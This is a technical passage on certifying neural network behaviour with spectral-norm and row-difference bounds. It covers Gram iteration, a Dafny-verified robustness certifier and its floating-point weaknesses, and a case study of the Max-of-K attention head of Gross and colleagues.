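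Gross and colleagues prove a more general version for sums of components. Suppose one component contributes f(x, y) to an output and another contributes g(y, z), where x, y and z are parts of the input, such as three tokens. Checking every combination of three tokens from a vocabulary of 64 takes 262,144 evaluations. Bounding f and g separately takes only 8,192, but it lets y have one value in f and another in g. The remedy is to choose a summary h(y) of the first component and use

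max (f + g) ≤ max (h + g) + max (f − h).

This holds for every h, because h cancels when the two brackets are added. The calculation still takes about 8,192 evaluations, plus the work of computing h.

For example, suppose y ranges from −1 to 1, f is 5y plus an error of at most 0.1 that depends on x and y, and g is −4y plus an error of at most 0.1 that depends on y and z. The separate maxima can add up to 9.2. Choosing h = 5y lets the large terms cancel and gives at most 1.2. A less accurate summary, h = 3y, gives at most 3.2. With the wrong sign, h = −5y, the bound can reach 19.2, which is worse than using no summary. Since all of these bounds are valid, one can compute several and use the smallest in the certificate.

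This protection covers only the choice of direction, strength or summary. The range of overlaps is a separate claim about the inputs, and the certificate holds only for inputs whose overlaps fall within that range. If a researcher gets the range 0.4 to 0.6 by measuring ten thousand samples, an untested input might still have an overlap of −0.2. In the worked example, the dominant part would then contribute −2 to the gap and the remainder could add at most 1.41, so the gap would be negative and the order of the two outputs must be reversed.

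The principle also applies to interpretations that are not rank-one matrices. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies replacement networks, which are sparse, more readable models trained to imitate part of a language model. It bounds the largest entry of the difference between the original computation and its replacement, over a set of inputs that includes synonym substitutions. This difference corresponds to the remainder. If it were ignored, a useless interpretation could look perfect. In the paper's example, a replacement that outputs the same safe features for every input would be completely stable, but its certified difference from the real computation would be large.

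A large certified remainder can mean either that the interpretation is poor or that the bound is loose. Ladner and Althoff distinguish the two by also searching for inputs on which the replacement fails badly, which gives a lower bound on the worst difference. In GPT-2, both this lower bound and the certified upper bound rise in later layers, so the growing error is not just an artifact of the method. Retraining one replacement network to be easier to verify cut its certified upper bound by about 90 percent. However, the guarantees have the same limitation as a sampled overlap range, because Ladner and Althoff build each layer's set of allowed vectors from the activations that altered sentences produce there. They do not derive it from the original inputs because current verifiers cannot carry such a set through the whole model.

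### When the split is worth making

The remainder has to be small compared with the gap that decides the answer, and a large singular-value ratio does not guarantee this. If the two coefficients in the worked example differ by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio is still 100, but the dominant part contributes only 0.4 to 0.6. The certified gap then runs from −1.0 to 2.0. For inputs of length at most 1 with an overlap of at least a, where a and d are positive, the split bound proves the sign when

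σ₁ / ‖R‖ > √2 / (ad).

This requires a ratio above 35 when the coefficients differ by 0.1, and above 354 when they differ by 0.01.

Certifying the order of attention scores can require an even larger ratio of the largest singular value to the norm of the remainder. For example, the dominant piece of a query-key matrix for the numbers 0 to 63 might give larger numbers higher scores, in equal steps that are the same for every attending token. Since u₁ and v₁ have length 1 and are spread over 64 entries, their entries are small, and even with a largest singular value of 100, each step raises the score by only 0.085. A remainder of norm 1 can change the gap between two scores by up to 1.41, so the split bound certifies the order only for numbers at least 17 apart. Certifying it for neighbors would require a ratio of about 1,670.

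The result also depends on how the certificate measures the remainder. If the remainder in this attention example is Gaussian noise, its row difference is typically around 0.4, well below the upper bound of 1.41 given by its spectral norm. Using the row difference directly would certify the order for numbers five apart. However, this requires computing every entry of the remainder, which takes more than linear time if the query-key matrix is available only as a product of smaller matrices.

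A full SVD of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 17 million entries, takes on the order of 69 billion operations. *Low-Rank Approximation by Randomly Pivoted LU* (2026) reports that finding only the k strongest pieces takes on the order of k times as many operations as there are entries, so the work for a single direction is roughly linear in the number of weights. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) notes that people are often willing to accept a suboptimal approximation if it is quick to compute. This is safe in a certificate because an inaccurate direction can only loosen the bound. A rigorous certificate can therefore use a randomized algorithm that finds a good direction with high probability.

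The bound on the remainder, by contrast, must be no smaller than the true norm, because an underestimate could make the whole certificate false. The Frobenius norm is a safe upper bound and takes linear time to compute when the remainder is available as a matrix, but it can be loose enough to undo the gain from the split. Suppose the matrix in the worked example is 64 by 64 and its remainder has 63 singular values equal to 1. The remainder's spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √63 ≈ 7.9. Using the Frobenius norm widens the certified range for the gap from [2.6, 7.4] to [−7.2, 17.2], which no longer determines the gap's sign. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* repeats a warning by Tropp that Frobenius error bounds are unacceptable in most cases of practical interest.

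For a product AB, one can split each factor into a rank-one piece and a remainder, A = A₁ + A′ and B = B₁ + B′. Then

AB = A₁B + A′B₁ + A′B′.

The first two terms have rank at most one, and finding their directions takes only a few matrix-vector multiplications, so the time is linear in the number of weights. Only A′B′ needs a norm bound. If A and B each have norm 10 and a remainder of norm 1, the product of norms falls from 100 for AB to 1 for A′B′. But for a longer chain, the bound on the last term is again a product of several norms, which is loose when the remainders resemble noise. Gross and colleagues face this problem in a trained attention head. Its query-key matrix has singular values of 7,440 and about 15, but a linear-time certificate can use the matrix only as a product of four factors.

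*Interactions between crosscoder features* similarly splits the input to each neuron in an MLP layer into the contribution of the largest feature and the combined contribution of the others. It computes the largest feature's effect as if that feature were alone. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so ignoring the other features changes the neuron's value by at most the size of their combined contribution. The error in the layer's output is therefore at most ‖W_out‖ times the Euclidean norm of the vector of these changes.

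In ordinary crosscoders trained on a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, so most of the computation falls into the remainder. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80 percent with about 20 percent more reconstruction error. Training can therefore create some of the dominance the split needs. But the strongest feature can differ for every neuron and input, and identifying it requires running the layer on that input, which a linear-time certificate cannot do.

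## Algorithms and machine-checked proofs: bounding the largest singular value soundly

The norm product bound and the split bound both use the exact spectral norm. Software has to approximate it, because no finite calculation gives the largest singular value of a general matrix exactly. A certificate needs an approximation that is never below the true value.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

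The usual method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th input direction by σᵢ² before rescaling, so v gradually aligns with the direction of the largest singular value and ‖Wv‖ approaches σ₁. A round needs two matrix-vector multiplications, which take time linear in the number of entries of W. Syed and Hu call the norm product bound arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, and give power iteration as an efficient way to compute it.

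The spectral norm σ₁ is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1. Power iteration evaluates ‖Wv‖ at only one of them, so its result is never above σ₁ and is usually below it. Take a matrix with singular values 4 and 3, and a starting vector halfway between the two corresponding input directions. The first estimate is 3.54, and three rounds raise it to 3.97. If the starting vector's component along the direction for 4 is only a millionth, however, the estimate is still below 3.01 after 19 rounds, and a program that stops when the estimate stops changing would return about 3.

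Small errors in layer norms compound across layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that certify a prediction with a single run of the network, using the margin rule. Under this rule, the certified distance is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound. If power iteration underestimates each of ten layer norms by 1 percent, a certified distance based on their product is about 11 percent too large.

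Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a 2021 certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that uses power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when it rescales a vector, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. This is harmless unless the weights are so small that the true length is less than 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every round, and so does the estimated norm.

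Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to any change of length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that distance that altered the predicted class for 8,682 of the certified images.

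### Bounds from above

The Frobenius norm is quick to compute and never underestimates the largest singular value, but it can be too large by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's rank. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested it on classifiers with five to twelve hidden layers, along with another quick bound, the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute values. These bounds overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over the layers, the overestimate reached a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which made every certificate vacuous. Frobenius norms also loosen the bounds for Gross and colleagues' attention head.

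A full SVD is much more accurate. Standard software computes one to many digits but does not prove them correct, so a certificate must include a check. Gross and colleagues count only this check toward a proof's length. It must show that the singular vectors are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other) and that the factors multiply out to the original matrix. With rounded numbers neither condition holds exactly, so the bound needs an allowance for error.

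*Details and Proofs for: Stability Analysis of Multivariable Digital Control Systems with Uncertain Timing* (2019) gives such a bound, due to Rump, which needs only approximate input directions. Let these be the columns of a square matrix V. If they were exact, VᵀV would be the identity matrix I, and VᵀWᵀWV would be a diagonal matrix containing the squared singular values. Let α < 1 be an upper bound on ‖I − VᵀV‖, let d be the largest diagonal entry of VᵀWᵀWV, and let δ be an upper bound on the norm of its off-diagonal part. Then

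‖W‖ ≤ √((d + δ) / (1 − α)).

This holds because any input can be written as x = Vy, where ‖Wx‖² is at most (d + δ)‖y‖² and ‖x‖² is at least (1 − α)‖y‖².

The Frobenius norm is good enough for α and δ, since overestimating the norm of a tiny matrix by a factor of several does little harm. For the matrix with singular values 4 and 3, input directions that are off by half a degree still give a bound of about 4.01. The calculation has to use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outward at every operation. Rigorous bounds of this kind are still an active research subject. *Verified error bounds for the singular values of structured matrices* (2025) develops them for computer-assisted proofs about differential equations.

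*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which needs no directions. Each step replaces the matrix by its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose with itself, which squares every singular value. After t steps, the largest singular value has changed from σ₁ to σ₁ raised to the power 2ᵗ, and it is much larger than the others unless they were almost equal to it at the start. The Frobenius norm of the result then only slightly overestimates this value, and taking the norm's 2ᵗ-th root gives a bound on σ₁ with an even smaller relative error.

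For singular values 4 and 3, the Frobenius norm is √(16 + 9) = 5. One step squares the singular values to 16 and 9. The Frobenius norm is then √337 ≈ 18.36, and its square root is about 4.285. A second step gives 256 and 81, with a Frobenius norm of about 268.5, whose fourth root is about 4.048.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.536 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 3.784 | 4.285 |
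| 2 | 3.920 | 4.048 |
| 3 | 3.973 | 4.002 |

The bound is valid at every step, so stopping early is safe. It is loosest when all the singular values are equal. With 512 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is 22.6 times the largest singular value, but the bound is only 10 percent too high after five steps and 0.3 percent too high after ten. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the method converges with any matrix norm, and that the bound stays above the true value if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

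Repeated squaring can produce numbers above the limit of standard double precision, about 10³⁰⁸. After 11 steps, for example, a singular value of 4 becomes 4²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10¹²³³. The program therefore rescales the matrix at each step and undoes the rescaling at the end. The matrix multiplication in each step is a more serious drawback, because it takes on the order of n³ operations for an n-by-n matrix. Gram iteration is still practical for a layer of a few thousand neurons.

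### Products and structured matrices

For a product of a tall matrix and a wide one, there is a way to find the SVD without multiplying the product out. Suppose A is n-by-d and B is d-by-n, with n much larger than d, as in a query-key matrix for n tokens. First take the SVD of each factor, A = U₁S₁V₁ᵀ and B = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ, where the S matrices are diagonal and d-by-d. Then

AB = U₁ (S₁V₁ᵀU₂S₂) V₂ᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only d-by-d. The columns of U₁ and V₂ are orthonormal, so multiplying by these matrices preserves lengths, and AB has the same nonzero singular values as the bracketed matrix. An SVD of the bracketed matrix gives those values, and multiplying its left singular vectors by U₁ and its right singular vectors by V₂ gives the singular vectors of AB.

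This factored SVD accounts for how the singular directions of A and B align, which the product of norms ignores. Suppose A has singular values 4 and 1, B has 3 and 1, and B's strongest output direction lines up with A's weakest input direction. The bracket is then diag(4, 1) · diag(1, 3) = diag(4, 3), so the norm of the product is 4, while the product of the norms is 12.

For n tokens and vectors of length d, the computation takes on the order of nd² operations, compared with n²d to form the product explicitly. Gross and colleagues list the same nd² for the low-rank treatment of their query-key matrix. With 64 tokens and vectors of length 32, this only halves the number of operations, but with 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 768, it reduces the number by a factor of 65. It is still about d times slower than linear time.

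The norm of some layers follows directly from their structure. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The singular values of such a matrix are the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients of its first column. For example, the matrix with rows (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5) has coefficients 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 and 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, so its norm is exactly 4.

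Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, train the Fourier coefficients of circulant layers directly, so computing a layer's norm only requires finding the largest absolute value among them. But they call the resulting certificates "geometric diagnostics (not robustness guarantees)". In one experiment, the circulant layers sit on top of a frozen image network, so their Lipschitz bound covers changes to that network's features but not to the image. The method doesn't apply to existing networks whose matrices lack this structure.

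### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues responded to the errors they had found by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which programmers specify what each procedure requires and guarantees, and a verifier checks that the code meets the guarantee for every permitted input. One guarantee is that the Gram iteration procedure never returns a number below the matrix's spectral norm. The main guarantee, robustness, is that if the program certifies an output for a distance ε, no change of length up to ε to the input that produced it can alter the predicted class.

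The certifier first computes a bound for every pair of classes. Let W₁, …, Wₘ be the weight matrices and let wᵢ be row i of the last one. The gap between logits i and j then has the Lipschitz bound

Lᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖Wₘ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

For the earlier matrix with rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), subtracting the two rows first gives the exact value of 2 instead of the overestimate of 20. But the bound still uses the ordinary product of norms for all the earlier layers. To certify an output, the program checks that the top logit exceeds every other logit by more than ε times the bound for that pair. This check takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

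The program calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding error. To stop the fractions from growing at every squaring, it truncates each entry to 16 decimal places, bounds the norm of what it has discarded, and adds that bound to the result. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. Two positive numbers whose product is x have an average of at least √x, so the answer is never too small.

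Tobler and colleagues' Dafny proof assumes some standard facts without proving them, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and that the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

| Images | Accuracy | ε | Time to compute the norms | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
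| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (color photographs) | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Here, soundness has little effect on the certified percentages, which are within 0.3 percentage points of those from Leino and colleagues' unverified program. On MNIST, adversarial attacks showed that the true percentage is at most 1.72 points higher than the certified one.

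These are favorable cases, however, because Leino and colleagues' training method rewards small Lipschitz bounds, so they provide little evidence of how tight the norm product would be for an ordinarily trained network. Even with this training, the bound seems loose on CIFAR-10. Murray attacked the same network and refuted robustness for 33.4 percent of the test images, leaving about 20 percent neither certified nor refuted.

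### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof assumes the network computes with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed amount. A network that rounds therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, and increasing the norms cannot correct for this.

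The slack in the norm product does not always absorb such small errors. Murray found counterexamples to the Dafny certificates for all three networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the distances in the table found no certified test image that rounding made vulnerable.

An adversary who controls the weights can exploit rounding errors much more effectively. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and an output bias to cancel it. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing and leaves the Lipschitz bounds unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cancel but their rounding errors remain. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within distance 0.3 that the network classified differently.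 The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger gap between the logits:

gap > Lᵢⱼε + E₁ + E₂.

Here E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at the tested input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within distance ε. Both are calculated from the layer norms and the precision of the number format. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. The share of images both certified and correct fell only from 95.40 to 95.17 percent on MNIST, but from 35.95 to 16.96 percent on CIFAR-10. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic gave a closer measure of the rounding error and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52 percent. The method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

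Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic instead of exact fractions, adding a proven bound on the rounding error at each step. Murray uses whichever of WᵀW and WWᵀ is smaller, so the first CIFAR-10 layer needs 512-by-512 matrices instead of 3,072-by-3,072 ones. Computing all the norms for that network took 19.5 seconds, and they agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits. However, Murray checked only the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant. The certifier itself is an unverified Python program, whereas in the Dafny version the verifier checked the code that runs.

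Gross and colleagues' certificates for attention have a similar gap. Their argument Q is about real numbers, while their program C and the trained models use floating-point numbers. Closing the gap would require bounding the rounding error in both C and the model, which they leave to future work.

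## A case study: seven bounds on the remainder of one attention matrix

Gross and colleagues studied a transformer that picks the largest of four integers, a task they call Max-of-K, where K is the number of inputs. The model is small enough that they could multiply out its query-key matrix and compare every bound with the true value. The matrix has a very strong dominant direction, so this is close to the best case for the split bound. Even so, the linear-time bounds on the remainder are 50 to 1,500 times too large.

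### How the model finds the largest number

The model has one attention head, no MLP layer and no biases. Each of its 64 tokens and four sequence positions has a vector of length 32. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. They then analyzed one copy, the main model, in detail. The numbers below are for the main model unless they are averages across all 151.

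The model produces its answer at the last position, so only the attention from that position matters. The token there is the query token, and the four tokens it can attend to, including itself, are the key tokens. Larger key tokens get higher scores, almost regardless of the query token, so after the softmax most of the attention goes to the largest number in the sequence.

The value-output path then copies that number. When the head attends fully to a token t above 5, this path adds more to the logit for t than to any other logit. Averaged across the models, the logit for t gets about 22 more than the others. Copying is unreliable for tokens 0 to 5, but this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in fewer than one sequence in 10,000.

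The other parts of the model contribute little. The entries of the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

The head divides each score by √32 ≈ 5.66 before the softmax. Increasing a key token by 1 raises the divided score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies the attention it receives by e^1.24, or about 3.4. A token four below the maximum therefore gets about 1/140 as much attention as the maximum. The query-key matrix contains the scores before division, where increasing the token by 1 adds about 7. An error of 2 in these scores is harmless, but an error of 100 could hide a difference of 14 tokens.

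### A matrix with one large singular value

The query-key matrix is a product of four factors,

M = E_q Q Kᵀ Ēᵀ.

E_q contains the token vectors with the last position's vector added to each, and Ē contains the token vectors with the average position vector added. Both are 64 by 32, while Q and K are 32 by 32, so M is 64 by 64.

The two largest singular values of M are 7,440 and just under 15, a ratio of about 500. Across the 151 models the ratio averages 620. The query side of the dominant piece is nearly constant, with all entries close to 0.124 (a perfectly constant vector of length 1 would have entries of 0.125). The entries on the key side rise steadily with the size of the number. The rows of the dominant piece are therefore nearly the same rising sequence, which matches the interpretation that the head attends more to larger numbers whatever the query token is.

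Even a singular value of 7,440 produces steps of only about 7 when it is spread over 64 rows and 64 columns. If the key side rose in exactly equal steps, each step would add 6.3.

The generic bound on the row difference of M is √2 × 7,440, or about 10,500. The actual largest gap between two scores in the same row is about 63 × 7, or 440. The generic bound is 24 times as large and doesn't rule out a head that attends more to 0 than to 63.

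Subtracting the dominant piece leaves a remainder with spectral norm 15, so its row difference is at most √2 × 15 ≈ 21. For tokens 40 and 30, the dominant piece puts the score of 40 ahead by about 70, and the remainder can change this by at most 21, so the lead is between 49 and 91. The bound was useless before the split, but the same argument now gives the correct order for any two tokens at least four apart, which determines most of what the head does.

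This calculation uses the SVD of M. With n tokens and vectors of length d, even the factored SVD takes on the order of nd² operations, whereas a linear-time calculation takes at most on the order of nd.

### Splitting all four factors

To get a linear-time certificate, Gross and colleagues remove the strongest directions from each factor and bound only what remains. They split E_q into the part along the dominant query direction of M, the top singular component of what is left, and the rest. They split Ē the same way, using the dominant key direction. From Q and K they remove only the top singular component.

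Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. In 35 of them at least one factor has rank one, so the certificate can compute them exactly at little cost. The other product contains only what was left of each factor:

E_q′ Q′ K′ᵀ Ē′ᵀ.

This is the remainder the certificate has to bound. There are 35 exact products, but grouping them shows that their sum has rank at most six.

The spectral norm of the new remainder is about 7.6, half the norm of what was left after subtracting only the dominant piece of M. Its largest entry is just over 1 and its row difference is just under 1.85. Since one token step is worth about 7, a remainder this small should rarely affect even the order of neighboring tokens. But finding the 1.85 required multiplying out the four factors.

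### The row-difference method

Gross and colleagues derive a bound that measures row differences directly instead of going through a norm. Let a be a row vector and B a matrix, and let δₖ be the largest gap between two entries in row k of B. The gap between entries i and j of aB is

(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ = Σₖ aₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

Each bracket lies between −δₖ and δₖ, so each term is at most |aₖ|δₖ, whatever the sign of aₖ. Therefore

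(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ ≤ Σₖ |aₖ|δₖ.

For a product AB, we calculate the right-hand side for each row of A and take the largest result. The gaps δₖ are the same for every row of A, so the calculation takes time proportional to the number of entries in A and B.

For the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3), this method bounds the row difference of the square more tightly than norms do. The gaps in the matrix's own rows are 0 and 6. The first row gives 4 × 0 + 4 × 6 = 24, and the second gives 3 × 0 + 3 × 6 = 18, so the bound is 24. The square has rows (4, 28) and (−21, −3), so its row difference is exactly 24. Multiplying the spectral norm of the square by √2 gives 41.7, and the norm product bound gives 45.3. The method is exact here because the constant row, which inflates the norms, has a gap of zero.

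The method loses precision when several rows of B have gaps, because it uses a separate i and j for each term and ignores cancellation between terms. If a is (1, −1) and B has rows (5, 3) and (4, 2), then aB is (1, 1) and the true gap is 0, but the method adds the two row gaps and gives 4.

For a longer chain, the method can be applied repeatedly. Let δ now be the column of row gaps of the last matrix, and write |A| for A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In a product A₀A₁A₂A₃, the row gaps of A₂A₃ are at most the entries of |A₂|δ. These can take the place of δ one step earlier in the chain, and so on, so the row difference of the whole product is at most the largest entry of

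|A₀| |A₁| |A₂| δ.

The calculation runs from right to left, multiplying a matrix by a vector at each step, and uses each of the remainder's 6,144 entries once. It resembles the absolute-value bound of Pintore and Després but starts from the row gaps instead of a vector of ones.

An intermediate option is to multiply some of the factors together until only two matrices are left, then apply the basic inequality. Gross and colleagues try every way of grouping the four factors into two and keep the smallest result.

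### The seven bounds compared

The table converts each bound into the smallest distance between two tokens at which the bound still determines their order, assuming each token step is worth 7. The next column gives the share of input sequences in which every number is either equal to the largest or at least that far below it. In these sequences, the bound proves that the head gives the largest number the highest score. The share for a distance g is approximately ((65 − g)/64)⁴. The √2 in four rows converts a norm into a bound on the row difference.

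| Bound | Value | Orders tokens at least | Share of inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True row difference | 1.85 | 1 apart | 100% | n²d |
| Row-difference method, two components removed from each factor | 5.67 | 1 apart | 100% | nd² |
| Row-difference method | 7.94 | 2 apart | 94% | nd² |
| √2 × spectral norm of the multiplied-out remainder | 10.7 | 2 apart | 94% | nd² |
| √2 × Frobenius norm of the multiplied-out remainder | 17 | 3 apart | 88% | nd² |
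| √2 × product of four spectral norms | 43 | 7 apart | 67% | nd² |
| Recursive row-difference method | 97 | 14 apart | 40% | nd |
| √2 × product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | never | almost none | nd |

For this model, n²d is 131,072, nd² is 65,536 and nd is 2,048. Gross and colleagues list the operation counts twice, and the lists differ for the row-difference method on two matrices. One list gives nd, but multiplying a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-32 matrix with the standard algorithm takes nd² operations, so the table uses nd². Computing the Frobenius norm of the multiplied-out remainder also takes nd² operations if one uses small d-by-d products instead of forming the whole 64-by-64 matrix.

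The value 5.67 is for a slightly different remainder, obtained by removing two components from every factor, including Q and K. The certificate then has more products to compute exactly, so 5.67 is only roughly comparable to 1.85.

Getting the order right is necessary but not sufficient. For about 96 percent of sequences, attending fully to the maximum puts the correct logit at least 7 above the others, but attending to a smaller number can favor a wrong logit by about 43. The maximum must therefore receive about six times as much attention as a single rival, which adds one or two tokens to each distance in the table. Because the linear-time bounds are weaker, certified accuracy falls from 0.64 to 0.29 when Gross and colleagues replace the nd² version of the row-difference method with the recursive one.

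### Where the precision goes

The Frobenius product is nearly 1,500 times too large, and the other norm bounds show how this error builds up. The spectral norm of the multiplied-out remainder is exact, but it gives a bound 5.8 times the true value. This is because the norm allows for inputs that mix all 64 tokens in the worst possible proportions, while a row difference involves only two tokens.

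Multiplying the factors' norms separately increases the overestimate by another factor of four. The four leftover factors have spectral norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the norm of their actual product is 7.6. Random matrix theory predicts a similar overestimate, a factor of 4.6 for four square Gaussian matrices. As with random matrices, each leftover factor in this trained attention head is mostly unaligned with the next.

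Replacing spectral norms with Frobenius norms multiplies the bound by another factor of 64. The four Frobenius norms are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, each about two and a half to three times the corresponding spectral norm. A gap of that size would be tolerable in a single matrix, but the ratios multiply across the four matrices. Gross and colleagues use the Frobenius norm because they know of no better bound on the largest singular value that can always be verified in less time than a full SVD.

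The row-difference method avoids the first of these losses because it bounds the right quantity, so its bound of 7.94 is tighter than the 10.7 from the exact spectral norm. However, it loses tightness by adding absolute values where the real calculation adds positive and negative numbers that partly cancel. For 32 independent Gaussian terms, the sum of absolute values is about √(2 × 32/π) ≈ 4.5 times the typical size of the ordinary sum. The nd² version has this loss once, and its bound is 4.3 times the true value. The recursive version has it three times, and its bound is 52 times the true value.

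Gross and colleagues also tried computing the average row's contribution exactly and bounding only the deviations from it. This loosened one bound from 7.94 to 8.05 and tightened another from 5.67 to 5.66. The method could gain almost nothing because the average row of the remainder has a norm of only 0.025.

The paper describes what the better bounds capture in terms of the token vectors. Once the two strongest components are removed, any two tokens have similar values in each coordinate, so the last factor has small row gaps. The paper doesn't give an equally short explanation of why the first three factors combine harmlessly. Without one, the certificate has to multiply those factors out, which is the step that takes more than linear time.

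The other trained models give similar results. The spectral norm of the multiplied-out remainder gives an average bound of 11.8, the product of spectral norms 46.8, and the product of Frobenius norms 2,670. The true row difference averages 1.99, with a standard deviation across models of 0.68, about a third of the average. The two product bounds vary by only 9 and 5 percent. They mostly reflect the sizes of the factors, so they are a poor guide to which model has a small remainder.

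### Is the remainder just noise?

Gross and colleagues call the errors that accumulate here "structureless". The entries of each leftover factor are close to normally distributed, and the factors' singular values look like those of random matrices. In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross said the remainder "looks roughly random", with a little structure. He also thought replacing the query-key matrix with its dominant piece would improve the model's performance. So by the usual standards of interpretability research, the remainder does nothing useful.

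If the factors were pure noise, replacing their entries with random ones should not change the size of the product. Gross and colleagues tested this in the main model with 100 trials. In each trial, they replaced the entries of all four leftover factors with random values, multiplied the factors and measured the row difference. The average was 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13 when they drew from the actual entries without replacement, and almost the same when they drew from a normal distribution. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the arrangement of the entries matters.

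They found some of the structure by looking at the remainder itself. Its positive and negative entries both tend to be larger in magnitude when the query and key tokens are both large numbers. They hypothesize that training allows bigger errors there because the other inputs are usually further from the maximum. The nearest of the other three inputs is on average about 15 below a maximum of 60, but typically only about 2 below a maximum of 8, so an error of the same size is more likely to change the answer when the maximum is small. This seems plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training on sequences with a different distribution of gaps.

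Calling the remainder "structureless" is therefore too strong if it means that the remainder behaves like random numbers. The term is more defensible if it means that nobody has found structure that would tighten the certificate. Knowing that errors are larger for large tokens does not explain why the four factors do not reinforce each other. That pattern also accounts for little of the looseness, since it raises the true row difference from about 1.3 to 1.85, while the recursive bound is 97. Nearly all of the excess comes from assuming that the factors combine in the worst possible way.

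The structure matters more for proposals to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behavior, which Gross and colleagues suggest as a possibility for future work. Treating the leftover factors as noise and adding a safety margin of three standard deviations to the average would give an estimate of 1.31 + 0.39 = 1.70, which is below the true value. An error of that size is harmless in this model, where a token step is worth 7, but an estimate based on a noise assumption needs some check that the assumption holds.

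### Alternatives to a worst-case bound

Filan pointed out that multiplying out the attention matrices does not take much compute, and Gross agreed that it would be feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000. Gross was concerned about networks with nonlinear steps between the matrices, because these have no single product to compute. The attention head is a useful test case because the same compounding occurs there and the right answer is known.

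Filan suggested computing a random sample of the remainder's entries and inferring from it how large the rest are likely to be. This takes little computation, since passing a vector through the factors in turn gives a single row in about 4,100 multiplications. But the certificate depends on the largest row difference, and a small sample is poor evidence about a maximum. Checking 8 of the 64 rows would miss a single bad row seven times out of eight. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details, including how to combine samples when several paths through a network share the same matrices.

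Another option is to change the network. In the same interview, Gross described projects that fine-tune models to suppress useless noise, so that even a crude bound on it would be small. He expected noise from circuits that do useful work elsewhere to be harder to handle, because training cannot simply remove it. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set means checking every pair. Gross suggested arranging the vectors systematically instead, so that a short argument could bound their overlaps.

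Gross was then starting the work behind *Interactions between crosscoder features* and correctly predicted that its whole-model bounds would be vacuous. As a remedy, the paper proposes finding decompositions that leave smaller errors at each layer.

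## A comparison across 151 trained models: certified accuracy

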